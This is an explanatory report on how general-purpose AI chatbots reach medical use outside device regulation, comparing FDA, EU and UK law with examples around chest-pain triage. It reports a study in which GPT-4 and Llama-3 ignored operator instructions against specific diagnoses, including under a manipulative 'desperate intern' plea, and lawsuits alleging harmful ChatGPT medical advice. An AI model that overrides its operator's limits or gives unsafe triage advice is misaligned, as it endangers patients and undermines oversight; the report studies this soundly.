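# How general-purpose AI reaches medical and workplace use without review

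## The reviews that normally come before medical use

Doctors, nurses and patients now ask medical questions of AI systems sold for general use. The same systems draft clinic letters, summarise records and explain test results. A new drug, scanner or diagnostic program normally passes several checks before anyone relies on it for patient care. Most of those checks assess one product for one stated purpose, so they are poorly suited to general-purpose AI.

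A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are products through which people converse with a language model. A general-purpose model is an AI model that its developer built for many tasks and offers without a specific medical or other regulated purpose. The same model can answer a question about chest pain, write computer code and plan a holiday. Clinical AI tools are products made for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. They may run on a general-purpose model.

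A general-purpose AI program can answer the same question differently on a second try because it usually picks its words partly at random. It can also produce false statements that read as smoothly as true ones, which engineers call hallucinations. For example, software meant to summarise a consultation could add a diagnosis that nobody had raised, according to *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, also notes that developers do not generally intend these broad models as medical devices. Intended use, meaning what the maker says or shows a product is for, largely decides whether device law applies.

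### From the laboratory to the ward

FDA's *The Device Development Process* lists five stages: concept, laboratory and animal testing, tests on people, FDA review, and safety monitoring after sale. An ethics committee and the hospital that buys the product each add a check that FDA does not run.

Chest pain is a useful example of how these reviews work. The decision is simple to state (go to emergency care now, or not), and wrongly deciding not to go can kill. Two existing products together illustrate most of the review steps. Queen of Hearts, made by Powerful Medical, reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and shows clinicians whether it indicates a heart attack that needs immediate treatment. NHS Pathways, the software behind England's 111 urgent-care phone line, works from symptoms alone.

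In laboratory testing, the maker checks whether the product works under controlled conditions. For software, this mostly means running it on stored cases with known answers, so the value of the test depends heavily on where those answers came from. According to Powerful Medical's *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG*, the company took them from blood tests and coronary angiography (X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries). The model therefore learned from blockages that doctors had found or ruled out, not just from another reader's opinion of the ECG.

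Before anyone tries the product on patients in a study, an independent ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, checks whether the risks to participants are reasonable and whether they know what they are agreeing to. According to *Developing New Drugs & Medical Devices*, from the patient guide SecondsCount, the board must approve a hospital trial and then monitor it, with yearly progress reports. Studies of a device that is not yet on the market may also need an investigational device exemption, which Ohio State University's *Device Development Process* lists among the standard US requirements.

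A clinical study then has to test whether the product helps real patients. Researchers run the study, often with the maker's money. Powerful Medical's *AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations* (2025) describes an evaluation that compared the software's readings with standard triage for more than 1,000 patients at three US heart centres. All of those patients had already set off an emergency treatment pathway, so the result reveals little about people at home deciding whether to call for help. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the new approach, give stronger evidence. One such trial, DIFOCCULT-3, has enrolled 6,000 patients to test whether a method of classifying heart attacks that uses the software reduces deaths within a year.

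Premarket review puts the maker's evidence in front of an outsider. FDA asks whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and the depth of the review rises with the risk. FDA distinguishes three routes:

- premarket approval, for high-risk devices;
- premarket notification, known as 510(k) and ending in "clearance", for low-to-moderate-risk devices comparable to one already legally on sale;
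- De Novo classification, for low-to-moderate-risk devices with no such predecessor.

The lowest-risk devices are generally exempt from premarket review. Powerful Medical (2026) announced in September that Queen of Hearts had been authorised through the De Novo route. The company still lists the DIFOCCULT-3 trial as active, so the authorisation came before the trial finished.

In the European Union, a maker must show that its device meets the legal safety and performance requirements before putting the CE mark on it. For most devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body (a certification organisation designated by a national authority) checks the evidence. Queen of Hearts and the symptom-triage software described in Infermedica's *Not all AI is created equal* both hold certificates in class IIb, the second-highest class. XUND, another symptom-checker company, says its notified body,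 TÜV Süd, audits it every year. In the lowest class, makers generally declare conformity themselves. NHS Pathways is in that class under UK rules, according to NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*. A device can therefore be called regulated whether outside experts have examined its file or its maker has only declared that it conforms.

No regulator has established whether the product will work with the patients, staff and computer systems of the hospital that buys it. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a model at other sites because it can fit too closely to the hospital where engineers developed it. NHS Pathways shows how many controls a product can have at this stage. Each service signs a licence with training and operational requirements, and users must complete the training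 for a new release before using it on live calls. Trained health advisors ask the questions, and clinicians can take over the call. NHS Digital treats any use outside the licence as a contraindication, meaning a situation in which nobody should use the device.

In postmarket monitoring, the maker and the regulator collect and analyse errors, harms and changes in performance once a product is in use. As Saliterman explains in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, US manufacturers have 30 days to report an adverse event, and FDA receives hundreds of thousands of device reports a year. A network of 280 hospitals contributes about 5,000 reports of its own. Software poses a further problem because an update can change the product. Powerful Medical locks its model so that it does not retrain during clinical use, and as of 2024 FDA had not authorised any AI device without such a lock.

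### What AI developers test before release

Developers of general-purpose models also do a lot of testing. They publish much of it in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its abilities, its risks and the tests used to assess them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Sonnet 5 begins with the company's policy on severe risks. Anthropic tested a larger model, Claude Opus 5, on software engineering, mathematics, computer use, professional work, healthcare and the life sciences, among other subjects. Anthropic reports that its safety tests for other models include child safety and resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

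Some release testing covers health questions and comes close to medical practice. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, OpenAI scores its models on realistic health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote, including whether the model sends people to medical care when it should.

The tests mostly measure general ability. McKinney and colleagues separate capability evaluation, which tests whether a model has the broad knowledge and reasoning that healthcare requires, from clinical application evaluation, which tests whether it performs in the setting where people will use it. A model can answer multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and still fail at a task that unfolds over several steps. Broader test collections help, but an average over many tasks can hide a bad result on one of them. McKinney and colleagues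 also describe successive stages of evidence, from tests on past cases, to silent running on live cases, where the output does not affect care, to randomised comparison against routine care. Most of what a system card contains belongs to the first stage.

Each medical task needs its own performance figures, as an example with chest pain shows. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain use a tool, and 50 of them have an emergency. A tool that always answers "no emergency" is right 950 times, an accuracy of 95%, but misses all 50 emergencies. A second tool catches 90% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and correctly reassures 80% of the other people (its specificity). It finds 45 of the 50 emergencies and sends 190 people to hospital unnecessarily. Its accuracy is only 80.5%, yet it is plainly the better tool. A general health score cannot determine whether five missed emergencies and 190 unnecessary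 trips are acceptable, because that is a judgement about chest pain specifically.

A revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about the company's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This applies at least as strongly to a medical task that the developer never set out to test.

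### The same question typed into a chatbot

Suppose a 58-year-old man feels pressure in his chest and asks a general-purpose chatbot on his phone whether he should go to hospital. He gets an answer in seconds. Some regulated symptom checkers exclude cases like his. Symptoma's *Medical Device* lists signs of a heart attack among its contraindications, and eMed tells people with severe or crushing chest pain that its triage tool is not suitable for them.

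| Step | Who asks, and what | Regulated chest-pain tool | Question typed into a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory testing | The maker: does it work on known cases? | Heart recordings with answers from angiography and blood tests | Partly done: general tests of health conversations |
| Ethics review | An independent committee: is the study fair to patients? | Required before a hospital trial | Missed: the man is a customer, not a study participant |
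| Clinical study | Researchers: does it help real patients? | Evaluation at three US centres; randomised trials under way | Missed, unless outsiders happen to study it |
| Premarket review | FDA or a notified body: is it safe and effective for this use? | De Novo authorisation; class IIb certificate | Missed |
| Buyer's assessment | The hospital or health service: will it work here? | Licence, training and technical requirements, as with NHS Pathways | Missed: no health service stands between the man and the chatbot |
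| Postmarket monitoring | The maker and the regulator: whom has it hurt? | Duty to report adverse events | Missed as a device duty: the developer may watch for errors but seldom learns what happened to him |

An unreviewed answer may still be right, but nobody had to find out beforehand how often such answers are wrong. For example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service inside ChatGPT, in January 2026. The first independent safety evaluation appeared in late February, after the public had begun using the service, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Mount Sinai reports that the service handled textbook emergencies correctly but rated more than half of true emergencies as less urgent than they were.

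Nobody checks what the man types or how he reads the reply, either. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study of chatbot triage, in which some users typed in incomplete information or misread the reply. An NHS Pathways call depends less on what the caller chooses to say, because the health advisor works through a fixed series of questions, with those about life-threatening problems near the start. A chatbot may ask a follow-up question, but the man decides what to mention and when to stop.

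### Three situations that people confuse

"Unapproved AI" can mean that no regulator or certified body has reviewed the product for the task. This status belongs to the product, so it is the same in every hospital. A general-purpose chatbot that advises on chest pain is unapproved in this sense whether a patient uses it at home or a consultant uses it on the ward.

"Without review" can also mean that staff use an AI tool for work without their organisation's approval, which is usually called shadow AI. The product itself may be reputable. Powerful Medical offers its app to individuals through app stores, so a doctor could use an FDA-authorised heart-attack detector without the hospital knowing.

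Unassessed use, meaning the use of a tool for a task nobody has assessed, is easiest to overlook when the tool itself is approved. For example, a hospital might buy a chatbot for letters and meeting notes and check its privacy and security. A few months later, a nurse might start asking it which patients in the waiting room to see first. The nurse has a proper login and the hospital has a contract, but nobody has measured how often the chatbot gets that ranking wrong. Unassessed use can also happen with shadow AI.

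The remedies differ, because blocking chatbot websites on hospital computers may reduce shadow AI but does nothing about the nurse's case. A hospital can also carefully test an unreviewed product on its own cases, which gives it some evidence about how the product performs on a task no regulator has reviewed. Review status can vary even within one app. The heart-attack module in Powerful Medical's app has FDA authorisation, while the other modules remain investigational in the United States.

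## Why American device law rarely reaches general-purpose chatbots

A product needs FDA review only if it is a medical device, and the legal definition of a device depends on the product's purpose. The definition is in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medicines and devices. As quoted in FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), it covers an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. It also covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body.

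Two companies could therefore sell the same language model and face different rules. A product advertised as an adviser for people with chest pain is a device, but one sold as a writing assistant normally is not, even when it answers a question about chest pain in the same words.

### What counts as evidence of intent

A disclaimer does not by itself determine a product's intended use. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the term refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertising, statements, the product's design and the way it reaches buyers. FDA added the reference to design in 2021. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021), a law firm analysis, lists further kinds of evidence, including instructions to a sales force, internal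 company documents, well-known uses and abuses of the product, and what consumers intend.

Under the regulation, FDA may find intent where a firm knows that people use its product for a purpose the firm neither labels nor advertises it for. FDA will not infer a new use solely because a firm knows that health care providers use its device that way, but this exception covers only devices that FDA has already authorised or has exempted from premarket notification. A general-purpose chatbot has been neither authorised nor exempted, and many of its users are patients rather than providers. Its developer's knowledge that people ask about chest pain could therefore count as evidence of intent, although the regulation does not make such knowledge decisive.

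FDA's procedure favours the developer. According to FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017), FDA first determines a new device's intended use during premarket review, mostly from the maker's application and draft labelling. Once the device is on the market, FDA can consider wider evidence of its intended use. A developer that does not regard its chatbot as a device files no application, so FDA has to raise the question of whether it is one.

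Intended use can also change when another company sells the product. Suppose a start-up licenses a general-purpose model and sells it as a chest-pain adviser. The start-up's intended use is medical, whatever the model's developer intended, and the start-up must label the product for that use.

### Four criteria for software that advises doctors

A chatbot that its developer openly intends to advise doctors meets the basic definition of a device, but it may still qualify for an exclusion that Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The exclusion covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. The software must meet four criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). That guidance is not binding, and a court could read the statute differently. To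 see how the criteria work, suppose a doctor asks such a chatbot about the 58-year-old man with pressure in his chest.

Under criterion 1, the software must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern of repeated measurements from the body. The chatbot meets this criterion if a doctor types in only the man's symptoms and one blood pressure reading. If she uploads his ECG trace, the chatbot has to analyse a pattern, and a function intended for that is a device. FDA treats a single blood test result as ordinary medical information, but it lists as a device any software that estimates the size of a heart attack from 24 hours of readings of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. An ordinary photograph becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, so software that analyses a phone picture of a rash also fails the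 criterion.

Under Criterion 2, the software must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, clinical guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and textbooks. FDA expects material from outside the patient's record to be independently verified, reliable and free of important omissions. A chatbot has a reasonable case for meeting this criterion if it works from a current guideline it has retrieved. The case is weaker if it answers only from its training, because the training text mixes guidelines with much other material and the doctor cannot see which part shaped the answer.

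Criterion 3 requires the software to support a health care professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. A list of possible causes of the man's symptoms meets this criterion, even if the chatbot ranks them. A statement that he is having a heart attack and needs a particular drug does not meet it, because the FDA regards it as a specific diagnostic or treatment output. The same chatbot can give either kind of answer, depending on how the doctor words her question.

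Criterion 4 is probably the hardest for a language model to meet. The doctor must be able to review the basis of a recommendation herself, so that she does not rely mainly on the software. FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what data they used, how they developed the algorithm and how it performed in clinical studies. One of the agency's examples is a tool that ranks depression treatments using a database of studies. FDA considers it a device because it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. A chatbot that ranks treatments without naming its evidence has the same defect. References would help, but they would not show how often the model is right about similar patients.

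Software for urgent decisions also fails Criterion 4, since the doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and this tendency grows under time pressure. Software that advises on chest pain is therefore unlikely to qualify for the exclusion. FDA lists as a device any software that uses ECG reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack, even though it doesn't analyze the ECG trace itself. Software that answers a question about long-term cholesterol treatment with several options and the relevant guidelines is much more likely to qualify.

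The US health secretary can bring an excluded software function back under device regulation, after a public comment period, if the secretary finds that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Why the exclusion does not cover software for patients

Criteria 3 and 4 both refer to a health care professional, meaning someone licensed, registered or certified to provide care. FDA concludes that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. For example, it lists an app that helps people with diabetes calculate their insulin dose as a device, partly because the app is not for professionals.

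The main reason is Criterion 4. The exclusion relies on a trained reader to notice a bad recommendation, and in its examples FDA assumes that the professional has "sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. Even with plenty of time, the man on his phone has no training to help him tell heartburn from a heart attack.

A ranked list of diagnoses may count as a device function when a product shows it to a patient, even though the same list may escape regulation when shown to a cardiologist. But the chatbots that patients use are mostly general-purpose products whose developers disclaim a medical purpose. If FDA accepts the disclaimer, the product is not a device, and the stricter treatment of patient software does not apply.

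FDA also leaves some patient software alone under other policies. The law firm Covington notes that the agency's drafts before 2022 proposed not enforcing device rules against certain decision-support tools for consumers. FDA dropped that proposal from its 2022 guidance and did not restore it in 2026.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on clinical decision support and on wellness products on January 6, 2026. Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger add that the agency had not sought public comment, which they consider unusual for changes this large.

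The main change for decision support concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 FDA had read Criterion 3 as requiring a list of options, which Covington points out was hard to follow when only one option made clinical sense. FDA now exercises enforcement discretion in that situation, meaning it does not intend to enforce requirements that legally apply, provided the software meets the other criteria. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that such a specific output still fails Criterion 3. The software therefore remains a device in law, and FDA could resume enforcement without a new act of Congress.

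FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of examples:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still treats it as a device to oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
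| Recommends one care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Gives a single diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when alternatives are highly improbable | Makes a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms |

The last pair comes closest to what a doctor might ask of a chatbot. But as National Law Review and Covington point out, FDA does not explain how it will decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate. This matters especially for language models, which can state one diagnosis fluently even when several are plausible.

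FDA also moved its objection to software for urgent decisions from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. A reference to urgency remained under Criterion 3 until the agency reissued the guidance on January 29. Covington sees no change in the overall approach, since such software remains a device either way.

The wellness guidance concerns products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes two kinds of software. The statute excludes software for general health from the definition of a device if it is unrelated to any disease. Low-risk software that links a healthy lifestyle with a chronic disease, such as an app that encourages exercise to reduce the risk of high blood pressure, falls under enforcement discretion. The 2026 guidance can also cover wearable sensors that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without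 piercing the skin, if the maker intends the readings only for wellness.

A chatbot that plans workouts fits this policy easily, but one that interprets symptoms does not. FDA says that a product is not a wellness product if its advertising, interface or functions include diagnostic thresholds, prompts for specific clinical action or guidance on treatment. The list also includes references to specific diseases, although elsewhere in the document FDA accepts some lifestyle claims that name diabetes or high blood pressure. The list follows a passage on sensors, so it is unclear exactly how far it applies to chatbots. FDA also says that falling under the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

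The law firm Honigman's alert *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* concludes that the two documents give makers some more flexibility but are not wholesale revisions. Software that analyses medical images remains a device, and FDA announced no new policy on consumer health chatbots. The decision-support guidance barely mentions AI, naming "AI/ML techniques" once as an example of a method that makers should describe. In August 2026, FDA addressed generative AI more directly by asking for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use it (FDA, 2026).

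### Device-like answers from unregulated models

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether ordinary language models stay within the limits for unregulated decision support when a user tells them to. They used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from May and October 2024. They called an answer device-like if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation in a time-critical emergency, whether or not the developer intended that use.

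The researchers wrote scenarios for cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. Each began with a prompt telling the model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, without FDA authorisation. The prompt ordered it to support professionals without directing their judgement, and to avoid specific diagnoses or treatments, especially in emergencies. The model then received three requests in turn:

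- a question about preventive care;
- an emergency suited to the setting (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke or opioid overdose);
- a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do, meant to make the model break its rules.

The researchers ran each scenario five times, collecting 25 answers from each model to each kind of request. They then repeated the experiment with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from FDA guidance.

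| Request | Prompt | GPT-4: device-like answers | Llama-3: device-like answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final answers) | Short or long | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | Short or long | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | Short | 80% | 36% |
| Plea from the intern | Long | 68% | 76% |

Both models followed the rules on preventive care, although Llama-3 sometimes began a device-like answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In emergencies, GPT-4 broke the rules every time without being tricked. The 48 examples did not lower either model's overall rate of device-like answers, and Llama-3 gave more of these answers to the intern after seeing the examples.

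Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but their summary of the answers gives some reason to doubt this. It lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis, acute stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat anaphylaxis or an overdose, and it can be dangerous in a stroke caused by bleeding. The study measured the type of answer and was not designed to measure accuracy.

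The study was also limited to two models, both now old, and two ways of instructing them, so its percentages should not be applied to current models. It took place outside a clinic, so it does not show how doctors would have used the answers. The legal comparison is less dated. The researchers used FDA's 2022 guidance, but emergency recommendations still fail Criterion 4 in the 2026 version.

The experiment shows that a developer could not rely on a written instruction to keep GPT-4 or Llama-3 within the exclusion. A hospital that adds a similar instruction to a newer model would need to test whether it works. The experiment does not show that either model was legally a device, because the definition depends on intended use, which the researchers set aside.

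### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimer

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, the day after FDA issued its new guidance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users could connect their medical records and data from fitness apps, then ask questions such as how their cholesterol was changing. They could also get help understanding test results, preparing for appointments, planning diets and comparing insurance. OpenAI first offered the product to a small group of users. More than 230 million people a week were then asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

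The announcement states that ChatGPT Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Fine print quoted in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* goes further and says the product is not "intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". This is close to a negated version of the device definition.

Some of the service's functions are easy to classify. Comparing insurance plans has no medical purpose under device law. Workout suggestions fit the exclusion for software that supports a healthy lifestyle, and software that only stores or displays records has its own exclusion. Functions that interpret a person's symptoms or results are harder to classify. When a product has both device and non-device functions, FDA assesses the device functions separately, so most of the service could be exempt while one part needed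 review.

OpenAI opened the service to all US adults on July 23. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of health conversations among early users had taken place outside the dedicated Health space. With permission, ChatGPT can now use connected health information in any conversation. The company also says it has trained its models to recognise when someone may need urgent care. The July announcement says that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace medical professionals, but it does not repeat January's sentence about diagnosis and treatment. That earlier disclaimer may still apply elsewhere.

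### The argument that it is already a device

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, a student fellow and a law student at Harvard, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that FDA already has the power to regulate ChatGPT Health. A single function with a medical purpose brings a product under FDA's authority, and the agency can consider the product's design and actual use despite a disclaimer. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT medical questions. Martin and Peile argue that if the company does not prevent users from seeking a diagnosis, that omission is part of the product's design.

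The last step of Martin and Peile's argument is the weakest, because failing to prevent a use is different from intending it, and known use is only one kind of evidence of intent. They also describe the product as lacking guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of training its models to direct people toward care. Finally, having the power to regulate does not oblige FDA to use it, as the agency's enforcement discretion shows.

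The argument would be stronger if it relied on what OpenAI built. The company connected medical records, offered to explain test results and trained its models to recognise urgent problems. These are deliberate design choices, and the regulation expressly mentions design. FDA's position that recommendations to patients meet the device definition also supports the argument. It is much weaker for a chatbot with no health features, whose developer merely knows that some users ask about their symptoms.

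Lawsuits can force companies to disclose internal documents, which may reveal what uses the companies had in mind for their chatbots. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT-4o told Scott Winters to stay in his recliner and not to treat his dizzy spells as serious until he had had at least 8 to 10 more. A couple of weeks later, he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the family in another case, over an overdose, has asked a California court to make OpenAI pause its healthcare products. These are allegations, and a state court's verdict would not bind FDA on device status.

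### The case for leaving chatbots alone

People have long looked up symptoms in medical textbooks and search engines, and nobody expects FDA to review a textbook before a patient reads it. A chatbot that explains the usual signs of a heart attack is like a more convenient reference work. But a chatbot goes beyond a reference work when it takes a man's age, symptoms and blood results and tells him whether to go to hospital. Martin and Peile make a similar distinction between ChatGPT Health and WebMD, a medical information website, because the chatbot adapts its answers to the user's own records. The line is not always clear, since a conversation can move from general information to personal advice within a sentence or two.

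Another reply is that doctors are free to choose their own sources and remain responsible for their decisions, so a doctor who consults ChatGPT is exercising professional judgement, much as she would with a book or a colleague. FDA Law Blog argues that the medical profession rightly shares responsibility for how devices are used. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

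Professional freedom is a reasonable defence of the doctor but a weaker one of the product. The exception for known use by health care providers covers new uses of devices that FDA has already authorised or exempted, and a general-purpose chatbot has no such settled regulatory status. Professional freedom also has no bearing on a patient who asks a chatbot for advice at home, with no professional involved.

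The practical objection is that FDA's usual method, one product for one stated use, would be slow and expensive if the agency applied it to every question a general-purpose model can answer. Such a model can answer questions about thousands of conditions, and its developer may update it often. Developers might respond by refusing to discuss health, which would hurt people who have no easy way to see a doctor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would bear these costs, including model developers and device makers, though it also says that a framework could be badly calibrated in either direction.

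FDA could review only the function that interprets symptoms or test results, which would avoid the strong objection to reviewing a whole model for every medical use. Such a review was easier to imagine in January, when ChatGPT Health was a separate space with its own menu entry. Since July, ChatGPT has been able to use a person's medical records even when helping them choose a restaurant, so FDA would first have to decide where the health function begins.

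## How European and British law treat the same chatbots

As in the United States, whether European and British medical device law covers a product depends on what its maker intends it for, so a chatbot sold for general use is usually not covered. But the EU accepts a narrower range of evidence about the maker's intent than the US does, and it examines medical software more strictly than Britain does.

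### How the EU defines and classifies medical software

Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Article 2 bases the intended purpose on the label, the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation (its assessment of the evidence that the device is safe and works). A recital, which helps courts interpret the regulation, adds that software for general purposes is not a medical device "even when used in a healthcare setting".

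Unlike the American rule, the European definition does not mention a product's design or known uses. A developer's knowledge that people ask its chatbot about chest pain therefore matters little in Europe unless the developer also promotes the chatbot for such questions.

Software that qualifies as a device needs a risk class. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs at least in class IIa, so a notified body has to assess it. The class rises to IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A literal reading of the rule would put most software for chest pain in class III. Official guidance softens this by making the class also depend on how far the software's output determines the decision,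 which helps explain why Queen of Hearts has a class IIb certificate.

Almost no medical software remains in class I, where developers can declare their own compliance, according to the law firm Bristows. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Rule 11. A Commission official said the change should keep software with limited effects on patients out of the higher classes, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Bristows points out that the lowest class for software with a medical purpose would still be IIa. A developer therefore needs a notified body if it makes a medical claim for its software, but needs no device assessment if it doesn't.

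### Whether a disclaimer protects the maker

Under current British law, the maker's intended purpose, as defined by the labelling, instructions and promotional material, determines whether a product has a medical purpose. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* explains this rule and reports a different view from delegates at the workshop, which the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held in February 2026. They felt that a chatbot telling a user "You have this disease" is likely to be a device whatever its maker intended, and that a disclaimer gives no protection because a product's function decides whether it is a device. MHRA says the document is not its policy.

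EU law does not support the strong form of the delegates' view either. Under the official guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, whether software is a device depends partly on the purpose its manufacturer describes. It also depends on function, including whether the software does more than store, transmit or search for data, and whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients. A medical function is necessary, but it does not replace the manufacturer's stated purpose.

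In *Brain Products* (2012), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, a company argued that a competitor's system for recording brain activity needed certification as a medical device, although the competitor did not intend it for medical use. The court held that a product for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. It added that software does not become a medical device merely because people use it in a medical context.

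*Snitem* (2017), which concerned software that helped doctors prescribe drugs in intensive care, gives better support to the functional view. The court held that software can be a device if one of its functions uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses, even if the software never acts on the body. But the manufacturer, Philips, already sold the product as a medical device, so the ruling did not establish that such a function overrides a maker's denial.

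A disclaimer still fails if the developer contradicts it. If a developer's terms of use rule out diagnosis but its website invites people to find out whether their chest pain is serious, the website is evidence of a medical purpose because it is promotional material. A disclaimer that agrees with everything else the developer publishes probably keeps a general-purpose chatbot outside EU device law. The case is harder if the developer disclaims diagnosis but also publishes its model's scores on medical conversations, because a court might treat those scores as promotion. Both rulings came before modern chatbots, and the court decided them under the directive that preceded the present regulation.

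### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Lölfing, a lawyer quoted by RAPS, describes the Act as a second layer on top of the device rules.

Under Article 6(1), an AI medical device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which Hogan Lovells notes means class IIa and above. Rule 11 puts nearly all AI software with a medical purpose in those classes, but a chatbot that is not a medical device falls outside them. On whether software counts as a device, MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, refers readers to MDCG 2019-11.

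Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk uses, and it applies whether or not a product is a medical device. Most entries concern fields such as employment, education and credit, but one covers systems for triaging emergency patients.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, such as documenting their models and, for the most powerful ones, assessing large-scale risks. None of these duties requires them to measure how well a model handles a particular medical task.

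Article 25 determines who is responsible when somebody gives a general-purpose system a new purpose. The Act distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, from a deployer, which uses a system in its work. A deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk;
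- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

After such a change, the original developer is no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider by supplying information and technical access. This duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital could then have a provider's obligations but need to negotiate for the documents required to meet them.

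### A doctor's question and a hospital's triage assistant

A doctor might paste the symptoms of a 58-year-old man with chest pain into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the likely diagnosis. This does not make the chatbot a medical device, because she has not changed the developer's labels, instructions or advertising.

The doctor's position under the AI Act is slightly less certain. The Act also defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, which suggests that a single question changes the chatbot's use but not its purpose. However, Article 25 expressly covers deployers, who normally change a system's purpose by using it differently. Even if use alone can change the purpose, it is hard to argue that one question about one patient makes the chatbot an emergency triage system. The doctor most likely remains an ordinary deployer, and neither law requires anyone to test the chatbot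 for her question.

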